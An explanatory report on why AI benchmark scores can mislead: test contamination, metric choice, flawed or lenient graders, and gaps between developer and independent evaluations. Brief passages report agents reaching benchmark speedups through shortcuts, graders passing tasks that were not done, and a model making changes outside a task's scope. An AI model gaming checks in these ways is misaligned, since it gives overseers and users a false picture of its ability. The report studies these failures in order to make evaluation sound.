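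On three versions of SWE-bench, Mythos Preview led the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by 9.5 to 24.4 points. To check whether memorization explained this lead, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorized. This model looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any model's attempt looked suspicious. At its main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced the lead by at most 3.5 points, leaving a lead of at least 6 points on each benchmark.

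The check is good evidence that most of the gain does not come from reproducing known fixes, but it can miss cases where a model has memorized the idea behind a fix and expresses it differently. Anthropic also reports gains on internal benchmarks that are absent from its training data, but it found some signs of memorization, and Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems it solved.

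The results for CharXiv, which asks questions about charts in scientific papers, show that test questions can leak into training data without inflating scores much. Anthropic found most of the questions, with their answers, in its training data. It then changed 100 of the questions or charts so that the correct answer was different but about as hard to find. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed versions than on the originals. With only 100 items, a few points of inflation could go unnoticed, and the changed versions may have been slightly easier, but recall of the original answers cannot have raised scores on the originals much.

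MMMU-Pro asks questions about images from sources such as textbooks and exams. Anthropic found many of these images in its training data. It could not write enough equivalent questions to measure the effect on scores, so it left the benchmark out of its report.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% with no tools and no extended reasoning. Some of those unaided answers came from long deductions, and Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy on short answers a better upper limit for memorization. Memorization probably inflated the score with search tools by much less than that. If the model had memorized 15.1% of the answers and always got those questions right, it would have solved about 84.6% of the others. If it could have solved the memorized questions at the same rate by searching, the leak added only 2.3 points.

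Testing models on new competitions avoids the need to detect leaks. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, and the model scored 97.6% on it, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The competition had only six problems, and two of the three language models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's. Still, the 55-point gain on problems that could not have leaked is strong evidence of real progress.

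Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer includes SWE-bench Verified in its summary of results, and its table of contents lists no section on contamination. It reports a score of 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid leaks. Writing new tasks removes the risk that a fix is already public, but only until people post the tasks and solutions online.

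## How the choice of metric changes the size of a gain

Like weak baselines, luck and leaks, the choice of metric can change the size of a reported gain. It can do so even when the models' answers stay the same and the grader makes no mistakes. The same improvement can be 25 points under one metric, 5 under another and almost nothing under a third.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the share of solved problems from 35% to 60%. The reported gain is 5 percentage points if researchers count correct steps and 25 if they count solved problems.

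The distortion depends on where the model starts.

| Steps correct | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising the share of correct steps from 50% to 60% adds half a point to the strict score, but raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. Both metrics rank the models in the same order here and differ only in the size of the gaps between them.

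Several current benchmarks score answers this way. *GDP.pdf* (2026), which tests models with questions about long professional documents, ranks them by the share of answers that meet every criterion on an expert's list. It also reports the average share of criteria met. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, ran the benchmark's 100 tasks, which have 1,275 criteria in total. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. If every task had the average number of criteria and a model met each one independently, those scores would mean meeting 91.7% and 90.0% of the criteria, so a 7-point lead would shrink to less than 2 points. The real shares are probably lower, because a model that misreads one table may fail several criteria at once.

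The strict score is reasonable, since a contract summary with one false date may be useless. But the choice of cutoff has a large effect on the score. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, a run passes if it earns at least 85% of the available marks and does not score very low on any component. Under this rule, 31.7% of runs pass. The pass rate would be 53.9% with a 75% cutoff and 7.4% with a 95% cutoff.

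The ranking is much steadier: rankings at cutoffs from 75% to 90% all had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%. Individual systems can still move many places when pass rates replace average marks. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code scaffold came 17th by average mark but 8th by pass rate, because only average marks give credit for partly finished work.

### Several attempts at each question

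Researchers often let a model try a question k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one try succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For k = 8, raising p from 30% to 35% raises pass@8 from 94.2% to 96.8%, a gain of 2.6 points, or about half the gain in p. A stricter metric, usually written pass^k, requires all k tries to succeed and equals pᵏ. The table shows how much a 5-point gain in p changes each metric.

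| Success per try | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 33.7% to 57.0% | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| 30% to 35% | 94.2% to 96.8% | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| 90% to 95% | 100.0% to 100.0% | 43.0% to 66.3% |

Pass@8 magnifies improvements in weak models and hides them in strong ones, while pass^8 does the opposite.

These figures assume that all the questions are equally hard. If a model instead always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@8 is 30%, and learning to solve another 5% of the questions would add the full 5 points. Two models with the same average success per try can therefore have very different pass@8 scores, and ranking models by pass@k can give a different order than ranking them by average success.

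Pass@k suits tasks where software can pick out the successful try, as unit tests do for code. Without such a check, pass@k can be badly misleading, since random guesses on a question with four options would score 90% on pass@8. Pass^k is a better measure for an agent that has to do the same job reliably. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for a test of data analysis.

### Counting only the nearest image

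The same problem affected metric learning. Musgrave and colleagues re-implemented the losses and also examined the field's metrics. Papers in the field usually report Precision@1, often under the name Recall@1, which depends only on the image nearest to the query.

Musgrave and colleagues proposed MAP@R instead. For a query image with R other images of its class in the collection, it looks at the R nearest images:

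MAP@R = (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(R)) / R

If the image at position i is of the right class, P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i; otherwise it is zero. The paper illustrates the metric with four possible results for R = 10.

| Correct images among the ten nearest | Recall@1 | MAP@R |
|---|---|---|
| The 1st only | 100 | 10 |
| The 1st and 10th | 100 | 12 |
| The 1st and 2nd | 100 | 20 |
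| All ten | 100 | 100 |

For the result with correct images in 1st and 10th place, P(1) is 1 and P(10) is 2/10, so the score is 1.2/10, or 12%. Recall@1 would not show an improvement from the top row to the bottom one.

The gap between real models also depends on the metric. On Cars196, with 128-dimensional embeddings, the ArcFace loss beat the much older contrastive loss by 2.3 points on Precision@1 but trailed it by 0.1 points on MAP@R, a difference well within random variation. ArcFace more often ranked a matching car first, but it was no better at placing the other matching cars nearby.

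The measured benefit of metric learning as a whole also depends on the evaluation metric. On the same dataset, with 512 numbers per image, training with the contrastive loss raised Precision@1 from 46.9 to 81.8 and MAP@R from 5.9 to 24.9. Precision@1 rose by more points (34.9 against 19.0), but this was an increase of about three quarters, while MAP@R more than quadrupled.

### A high score for an untrained network

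Metric learning papers also reported normalized mutual information, or NMI. To compute it, researchers sort the images into clusters and measure how much an image's cluster reveals about its class, on a scale from 0 to 100. Musgrave and colleagues found that an untrained GoogLeNet with random parameters scored 81.2 on Stanford Online Products, but only 23.6 on the bird dataset and 19.1 on the car dataset.

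The cause is the number of classes, about 20,000 in the products dataset and about 200 in the others. Suppose a test contains 10,000 products with five photographs each, and someone sorts the photographs at random into 10,000 clusters of five. Before anyone knows a photograph's cluster, it could show any of 10,000 products, an uncertainty of ln(10,000) = 9.21. Once the cluster is known, at most five products remain, an uncertainty of no more than ln(5) = 1.61. With clusters and classes of equal size, NMI is the share of the uncertainty that the cluster removes:

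NMI ≥ (9.21 − 1.61) / 9.21 = 0.83

Random sorting therefore scores at least 83. With 100 classes of 50 images, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 15. A new method that scored 90 on such a product dataset would look nearly perfect, but it would have closed less than half the gap between random sorting and a perfect score. Adjusted mutual information corrects for the score expected by chance but still depends on how the images are clustered.

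### Sudden jumps in ability

The choice of metric is also central to a dispute about how language models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, developers may get no warning from smaller models.

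*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size. If a correct answer needs L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly the chance per token raised to the power L, as in the ten-step example. As models grow, that chance stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue, but its curves resemble the published ones.

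"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden. It used GPT-3 and related models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On longer answers, accuracy rose suddenly with model size. Scoring the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right showed smooth improvement instead.

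Small tests make a jump look sharper. A model that gets 60% of steps right in the ten-step example solves 0.6% of problems. On a test of 100 problems, it has a 55% chance of solving none and appearing completely unable to do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade. This count is weaker evidence than the re-scoring, because a metric used on more tasks has more chances to show a jump. For another model family, LaMDA, jumps in multiple-choice grades disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

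Other results are harder to explain by the metric. The 2022 paper showed three tasks with jumps under every available metric, including some that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues class one of those metrics, a version of ROUGE, as nonlinear or discontinuous, so partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tipping points with continuous metrics too. It tested models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, at different points in their training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

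*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds, testing them on addition problems of lengths not seen in training. The models fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even on a continuous metric (the highest loss on any single token of the answer). If researchers train only one model of each size, a move from the worse group to the better one can look like a sudden effect of size when it is partly luck.

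*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports Schaeffer and colleagues. Across 19 models, scores on its reasoning problems stayed near zero until training used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose abruptly. A regression fitted to the 14 weaker models correctly predicted how the five strongest would perform on every intermediate step. It failed only at the last step, a simple division, where errors from the earlier steps had accumulated.

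The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. The choice of metric is therefore a good first explanation for a jump, but the only way to check it is to re-score the outputs with a continuous metric. A jump that the metric explains can still matter in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a model that goes from 35% to 60% correct has become much more useful. The smooth curve gives a better chance of predicting that change.

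### Combining many tasks into one score

Most leaderboards combine several tests into one score, which depends on the tests included, their weights and the method of combining them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on the leading benchmarks of the time. SuperGLUE averaged eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of those tasks, six of the 55 models came first for at least one choice. On Long Range Arena, a test of models for long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks for which the paper gives separate rankings.

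The study did not measure how much of the disagreement was due to chance, and many of the 55 models were variants of one design, so small random differences could easily have changed the winner. The results show that first place could easily change, but they do not show that each task truly favored a different model.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, ran a similar test on a far larger set of language models, the 4,576 on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the benchmarks. The winner changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models reached first place. Even with weights close to equal, the winner changed 12% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

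Dropping a benchmark can change the ranking of models even if the benchmark seems redundant. MMLU-Pro and BBH, two of the six benchmarks, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. Including both benchmarks effectively double-counts whatever they share.

The way a leaderboard combines scores can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model B scores 70, 65 and 65. A has the higher average, 70 to 66.7, but B wins two of the three tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compared averaging scores with counting wins by asking how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. On the 24 tasks of BBH, with 4,507 models, the median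 was 13 tasks for a plain average and 22 for the mean win rate, which counts how many other models a model beats on each task.

A very high score on one task can raise a plain average a lot, but once a model leads a task, scoring higher on it does not improve its win rate. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task puts the model first there and leaves its other scores unchanged, so their counts are useful for comparing the rules but not for estimating what real manipulation would take. The win rate also has drawbacks, because it ignores the size of each lead and can change when other models join the leaderboard.

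Changing the weights in a combined score can change the gap between models while barely changing their order. *StoreBench* (2026), in which AI agents run an online store, normally gives 70% of the weight to business results and the rest to reliability and continuity. When business results counted for 50% or 100% instead, the top four of the seven models and the last one kept their places, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped. The gap between first and last ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the weights.

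The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely used summary of the strongest models' ability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared its ranking of 20 models with other measures of ability and found correlations from 0.75, for votes by visitors to Arena, to 0.97, for the science test GPQA Diamond. The 0.97 slightly overstates the agreement because GPQA was then part of the index. Broad differences between models thus tend to remain when the index changes, but the order of closely matched models may not. For example, Artificial Analysis added two tests in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 led AA-Briefcase while GPT-6 Astra led GDP.pdf.

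Version 5.0.1 of the index gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf a weight of 5%. After the index's formula converts ratings into scores, an extra 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase add 0.75 points to the index, while an extra 7 percentage points on GDP.pdf add 0.35. The weights reflect a judgment about which kinds of work matter, and a reader whose work differs may need different weights.

### Choosing the metric

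The right metric depends on how people will use the score. Someone who looks only at the first search result needs Precision@1, and someone who wants every picture of a product needs MAP@R. A company choosing a model for one kind of work should test models on that work. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from many English and Korean benchmarks by subject and skill, and found that the models that score best on a mixture of questions built for a particular use can differ from those that lead general benchmarks.

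Researchers should also fix the metric, cutoff and weights before they see the results. A team that computes five metrics and reports the one with the largest gain is selecting results in the same way as a team that reports its best run. Results under other reasonable metrics are still useful if readers know which metric was the main one from the start.

Organizers of long-running indexes have to replace tests because models eventually solve the old ones. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index no longer includes tests that made up 54% of the index in the weights published in June 2026. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates during major model launches to keep the index stable. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, the top models' scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below, although the models had not changed. Scores from different versions therefore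 cannot show progress unless the organizer runs the same models on both.

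## Faulty tasks and faulty graders

Even a well-chosen metric is misleading if the grader marks answers wrongly. Most of the evidence about grading errors comes from programming benchmarks, where engineers can read a task and its tests and judge whether they are fair.

### How hidden tests grade a patch

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the issue report and the code as it stood before the original fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group failed before the original fix and should now pass, and the other already passed and should still pass. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

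Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. A test can be too strict and reject a correct patch that works differently, which lowers scores. It can also be too lenient and accept an incomplete patch, which raises them. Suppose a share f of tasks reject every patch, a share g accept every patch, and a model solves a share p of the others. Then

score = g + (1 − f − g) × p

If f is 16% and g is 5%, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 76.1% and one that solves 80% scores 68.2%. The two errors partly cancel in each score, but both shrink the gap between the models, in this case from 10 points to 7.9. The models' ranking stays the same unless one does better on the faulty tasks, for example by guessing what a strict test requires.

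### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already a corrected version of SWE-bench. To make it, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original in 2024, and kept 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw that any of them reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

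| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behavior that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task from the Python code checker pylint is to make a diagram generator take account of type hints, which are annotations in code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the task description doesn't include that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests can check what it does.

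In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the original fix dealt with three reported problems, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 tended to fail. This was a good way to find tests that are too strict, but models usually pass tasks whose tests are too lenient, so most of those tasks would be among the 362 that nobody reviewed.

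### Scores above the apparent ceiling

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system cards lists higher scores for Claude Opus 4.8 (88.6%), Mythos Preview (93.9%) and Claude Mythos 5 (95.5%). A score of 95.5% means passing about 477.5 tasks on average. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 59.5 of the flawed ones, or 73%.

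One explanation is that many of the flawed tasks are solvable. OpenAI's selection included tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs, although OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. A capable model may guess a likely function name or fix related problems that the description does not mention.

OpenAI may also have counted too many tasks as flawed. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid, using a strict standard to get an upper estimate. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks in the whole benchmark are invalid. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

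| Estimate | Flawed tasks | Ceiling if none can be passed | Share of them Mythos 5 must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | at least 73% |
| Brand and Denain, upper | 50 | 90% | at least 55% |
| Brand and Denain, lower | 25 | 95% | at least 10% |

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides more evidence of overcounting. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked programmers who maintain three of the 12 projects to review 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. They would probably have found more if over half of the hard tasks had unfair tests. However, the 95% confidence interval for one in 27 reaches 19%, and maintainers may reject a working patch if its code is poor.

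The remaining explanation is that models remember some of the original fixes, as OpenAI's contamination probe showed, and so do not have to guess a function's name. It would help separate memory from skill to compare pass rates on tasks that require an arbitrary name with pass rates on tasks where a careful programmer could infer the missing requirement. Without that comparison, a score of 95.5% shows that models can pass some of the 82 tasks, but does not explain how they do it.

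The flawed tasks also make comparisons between the best models less reliable. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points, or about 35 tasks, so its whole lead could come from the 82 flawed tasks. Anthropic still reported results on the benchmark for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, five months after OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting them.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark comes from Scale AI, which supplies training and test data. Its tasks are longer but again come from the history of real projects. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

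OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

- **Agents with a human supervisor.** AI agents inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision.
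- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a judgment from the description, tests and original fix before looking at the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

The agent-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). The two differed most on lenient tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

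| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Main fault: lenient tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Main fault: strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions | about 170 | about 180 |

The two reviews therefore found nearly the same number of tasks unfair to the model. Their judgments about the type of fault overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

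Some faults are tiny. One task describes exactly how to format a table of contents and shows a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Both totals could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers had access to the automated analysis, which may have brought the two results closer together. OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, so an audit by an organization without a stake in the ranking would be useful.

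### What the rise on SWE-Bench Pro means

According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 of 731 tasks) in eight months. If every task with an unfair requirement were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 77% by the agents' count of such tasks and 75% by the engineers'. The top model must therefore have passed at least 26 (15%) of the unfair tasks by the agents' count, or 36 (20%) by the engineers'. This excess is much smaller than on SWE-bench Verified, and a few good guesses about missing requirements might account for it.

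Broken tasks probably do not explain most of the rise. Even if models had failed all 249 of them at the start and passed them all at the end, these tasks would have added 34.1 points. At least 22.9 of the 57 points therefore came from tasks that the engineers did not judge broken. The real contribution of those other tasks is probably much higher, since models are unlikely to have improved most on tasks with contradictory instructions.

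Some of the remaining gain may come from leaks and better scaffolds, which can add nearly ten points on this benchmark. The 80.3% score is a poor measure of how many such problems a model can solve, but the rise is good evidence that models improved.

### Whether maintainers would accept passing patches

A patch that passes every test may still break something the tests do not cover, or be too badly written to keep. The main part of METR's study measured how often this happens. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into their project, without knowing who or what had written it.

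The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences in taste or changed standards. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept 25%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 25%/0.68, or about 37%.

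After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals do not include.

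Only some of the rejections are grading errors in the narrow sense. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, faults that SWE-bench Verified was never presented as measuring. The reasons also differed between models, with GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

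The models had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, which made the review harder on them than real work would be. However, METR made it easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR does not claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

METR's evidence on the pace of progress is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

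Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark from the data company Snorkel, shows how judging quality can change the order of models. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one that also accounts for design preferences and a judge's score for taste. The table uses figures from Ehrenberg (2026), *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of basic rate kept |
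|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first to last among these four. This fits METR's finding about GPT-5, but a judge of taste is also a grader, and it may favor one developer's style for reasons that users do not share.

### Speed benchmarks whose reference solutions are not reliably faster

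In some benchmarks, an agent has to make a program run faster without changing what it does. The grader has to time the program, and running times vary with the machine and with what else is running on it. Each task comes with a reference patch, which a human programmer wrote to speed up the program, for comparison with agents' patches.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether these reference patches still work as intended. They ran all 740 from three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each. They then applied each benchmark's original rule for admitting tasks. GSO, for example, requires a program to run at least 1.2 times as fast in most cases.

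| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |

The typical reference patch in SWE-Perf barely changes the running time, so even a small fluctuation can reverse the result, although timing was no noisier than on the other two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the change is so small because SWE-Perf times the projects' ordinary unit tests, while the other two use workloads designed to strain the slow part of the code.

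Requiring success in all 12 runs is strict, and a task that fails once may still be informative on average. The 48 SWE-Perf patches that were faster every time probably do speed up the code, because a patch with no effect would be faster in all 12 runs only about once in 4,000 tries if the runs were independent. But for most of the benchmark, comparison with the reference patch is a poor measure of an agent's skill.

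A sound reference does not guarantee a sound ranking. SWE-fficiency divides each agent's speedup by the reference speedup to get a ratio r, replaces any r below 0.001 with 0.001, and combines the N tasks with a harmonic mean:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

An agent that matched the reference on all 498 tasks would score 1. If it matched on 497 and had the minimum ratio on the last, it would score 498/(497 + 1,000) = 0.33. For the eight real agents that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight. When they raised the minimum ratio to 0.5 to limit the penalty for a single bad task, six of the eight agents changed rank, and the one using GPT-5 fell from second to fifth.

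A heavy penalty may suit a user who cannot tolerate a severe slowdown, but the score would mislead readers who take it as a measure of typical performance.

### What repairs have achieved

The simplest repair is to remove tasks that cannot be graded properly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch runs only 484 of its tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. Leaving these out hardly changes scores; GPT-5 Mini, for example, would get 59.8% instead of 59.9%. This repair removes technical failures but does not fix tests that require a function name the task description never mentions.

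Running the reference solution through the grader can catch more serious faults. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and must write code that behaves the same way. When testing Claude Fable 5.1 on it in September 2026, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program passed less than 90% of the tests. On the other tasks, Anthropic counted only the tests that the original program passed. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because of ambiguities, missing information or typos.

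Lenient graders need a different kind of check. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues found that most of ten popular agent benchmarks could award near-perfect scores without the task being done. They then repaired four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, and cut the share of tasks with this flaw from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, had none left after at most three rounds of repair. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a speed benchmark, found that some large speedups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark, so it combines timing with hidden correctness tests and a review of how the agent worked.

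OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models, so that each task's description and tests agree from the start. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, comes close to this. Project maintainers wrote the tasks, Cognition's researchers reviewed each one and solved a random subset by hand, and the grader checks the quality of the code as well as whether it works.

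A more demanding grader still involves choices that people can dispute. FrontierCode fails a patch that changes any file outside the task's scope, even if the change is correct and helpful. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 work harder on each task, the model met more of the correctness criteria, but its overall score fell because it made more small changes nobody had asked for. A maintainer who wants tidy patches would agree with the lower score, but a user who welcomes an extra line of documentation would not.

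## Independent evaluation of frontier models' capabilities

Most of the scores published with a new AI model come from the company that built it. The company chooses the benchmarks, the harness and the number of attempts, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Outside organizations therefore repeat many of the tests, and some write new ones that developers have not seen. Their results tend to match the developers' on simple question-and-answer tests. When models work as agents, outside scores can be well below the developers' scores and are occasionally above them.

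### What an outsider can control

An outside evaluator can give every model the same instructions, tools and token limit. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, for example, each model normally gets the same short prompt and the same tools for running commands and editing files. An attempt ends once the model has used 2 million tokens, not counting text reread from a cache. The model has no network access, and Epoch deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix.

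These choices can also cause an evaluation to understate what a model can do. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits, then re-ran important models. Their scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data, so they cannot rule out that test questions leaked into it. They also do not know how many unreleased variants a developer tested before choosing one to publish. Even an evaluator with special access may be unable to share what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence that Anthropic let METR examine about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that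 this evidence could help other AI developers. As a result, readers cannot check much of the reasoning for themselves.

### Agreement on a simple test

GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, each with four possible answers. Popular evaluation programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI still found that developers' reported scores match those from independent runs.

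Epoch also ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch repeated the test without changing anything, so the differences between settings may be due to chance. Epoch could have missed an effect of two or three points, but larger effects are unlikely for this kind of model and test.

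Agreement between developers' and independent evaluators' scores on GPQA Diamond shows that developers report their scores on it accurately. The scores could still be inflated, because a leaked question would help a model equally in both runs.

### How much depends on the harness

The choice of scaffold affects scores on agent benchmarks far more than the choice of prompt affects scores on GPQA Diamond. Epoch found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%.

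A model's score can also depend on the interface the evaluator uses to reach it. Outside evaluators usually send questions to a company that hosts the model, using a standard interface that many hosts accept. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service test, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

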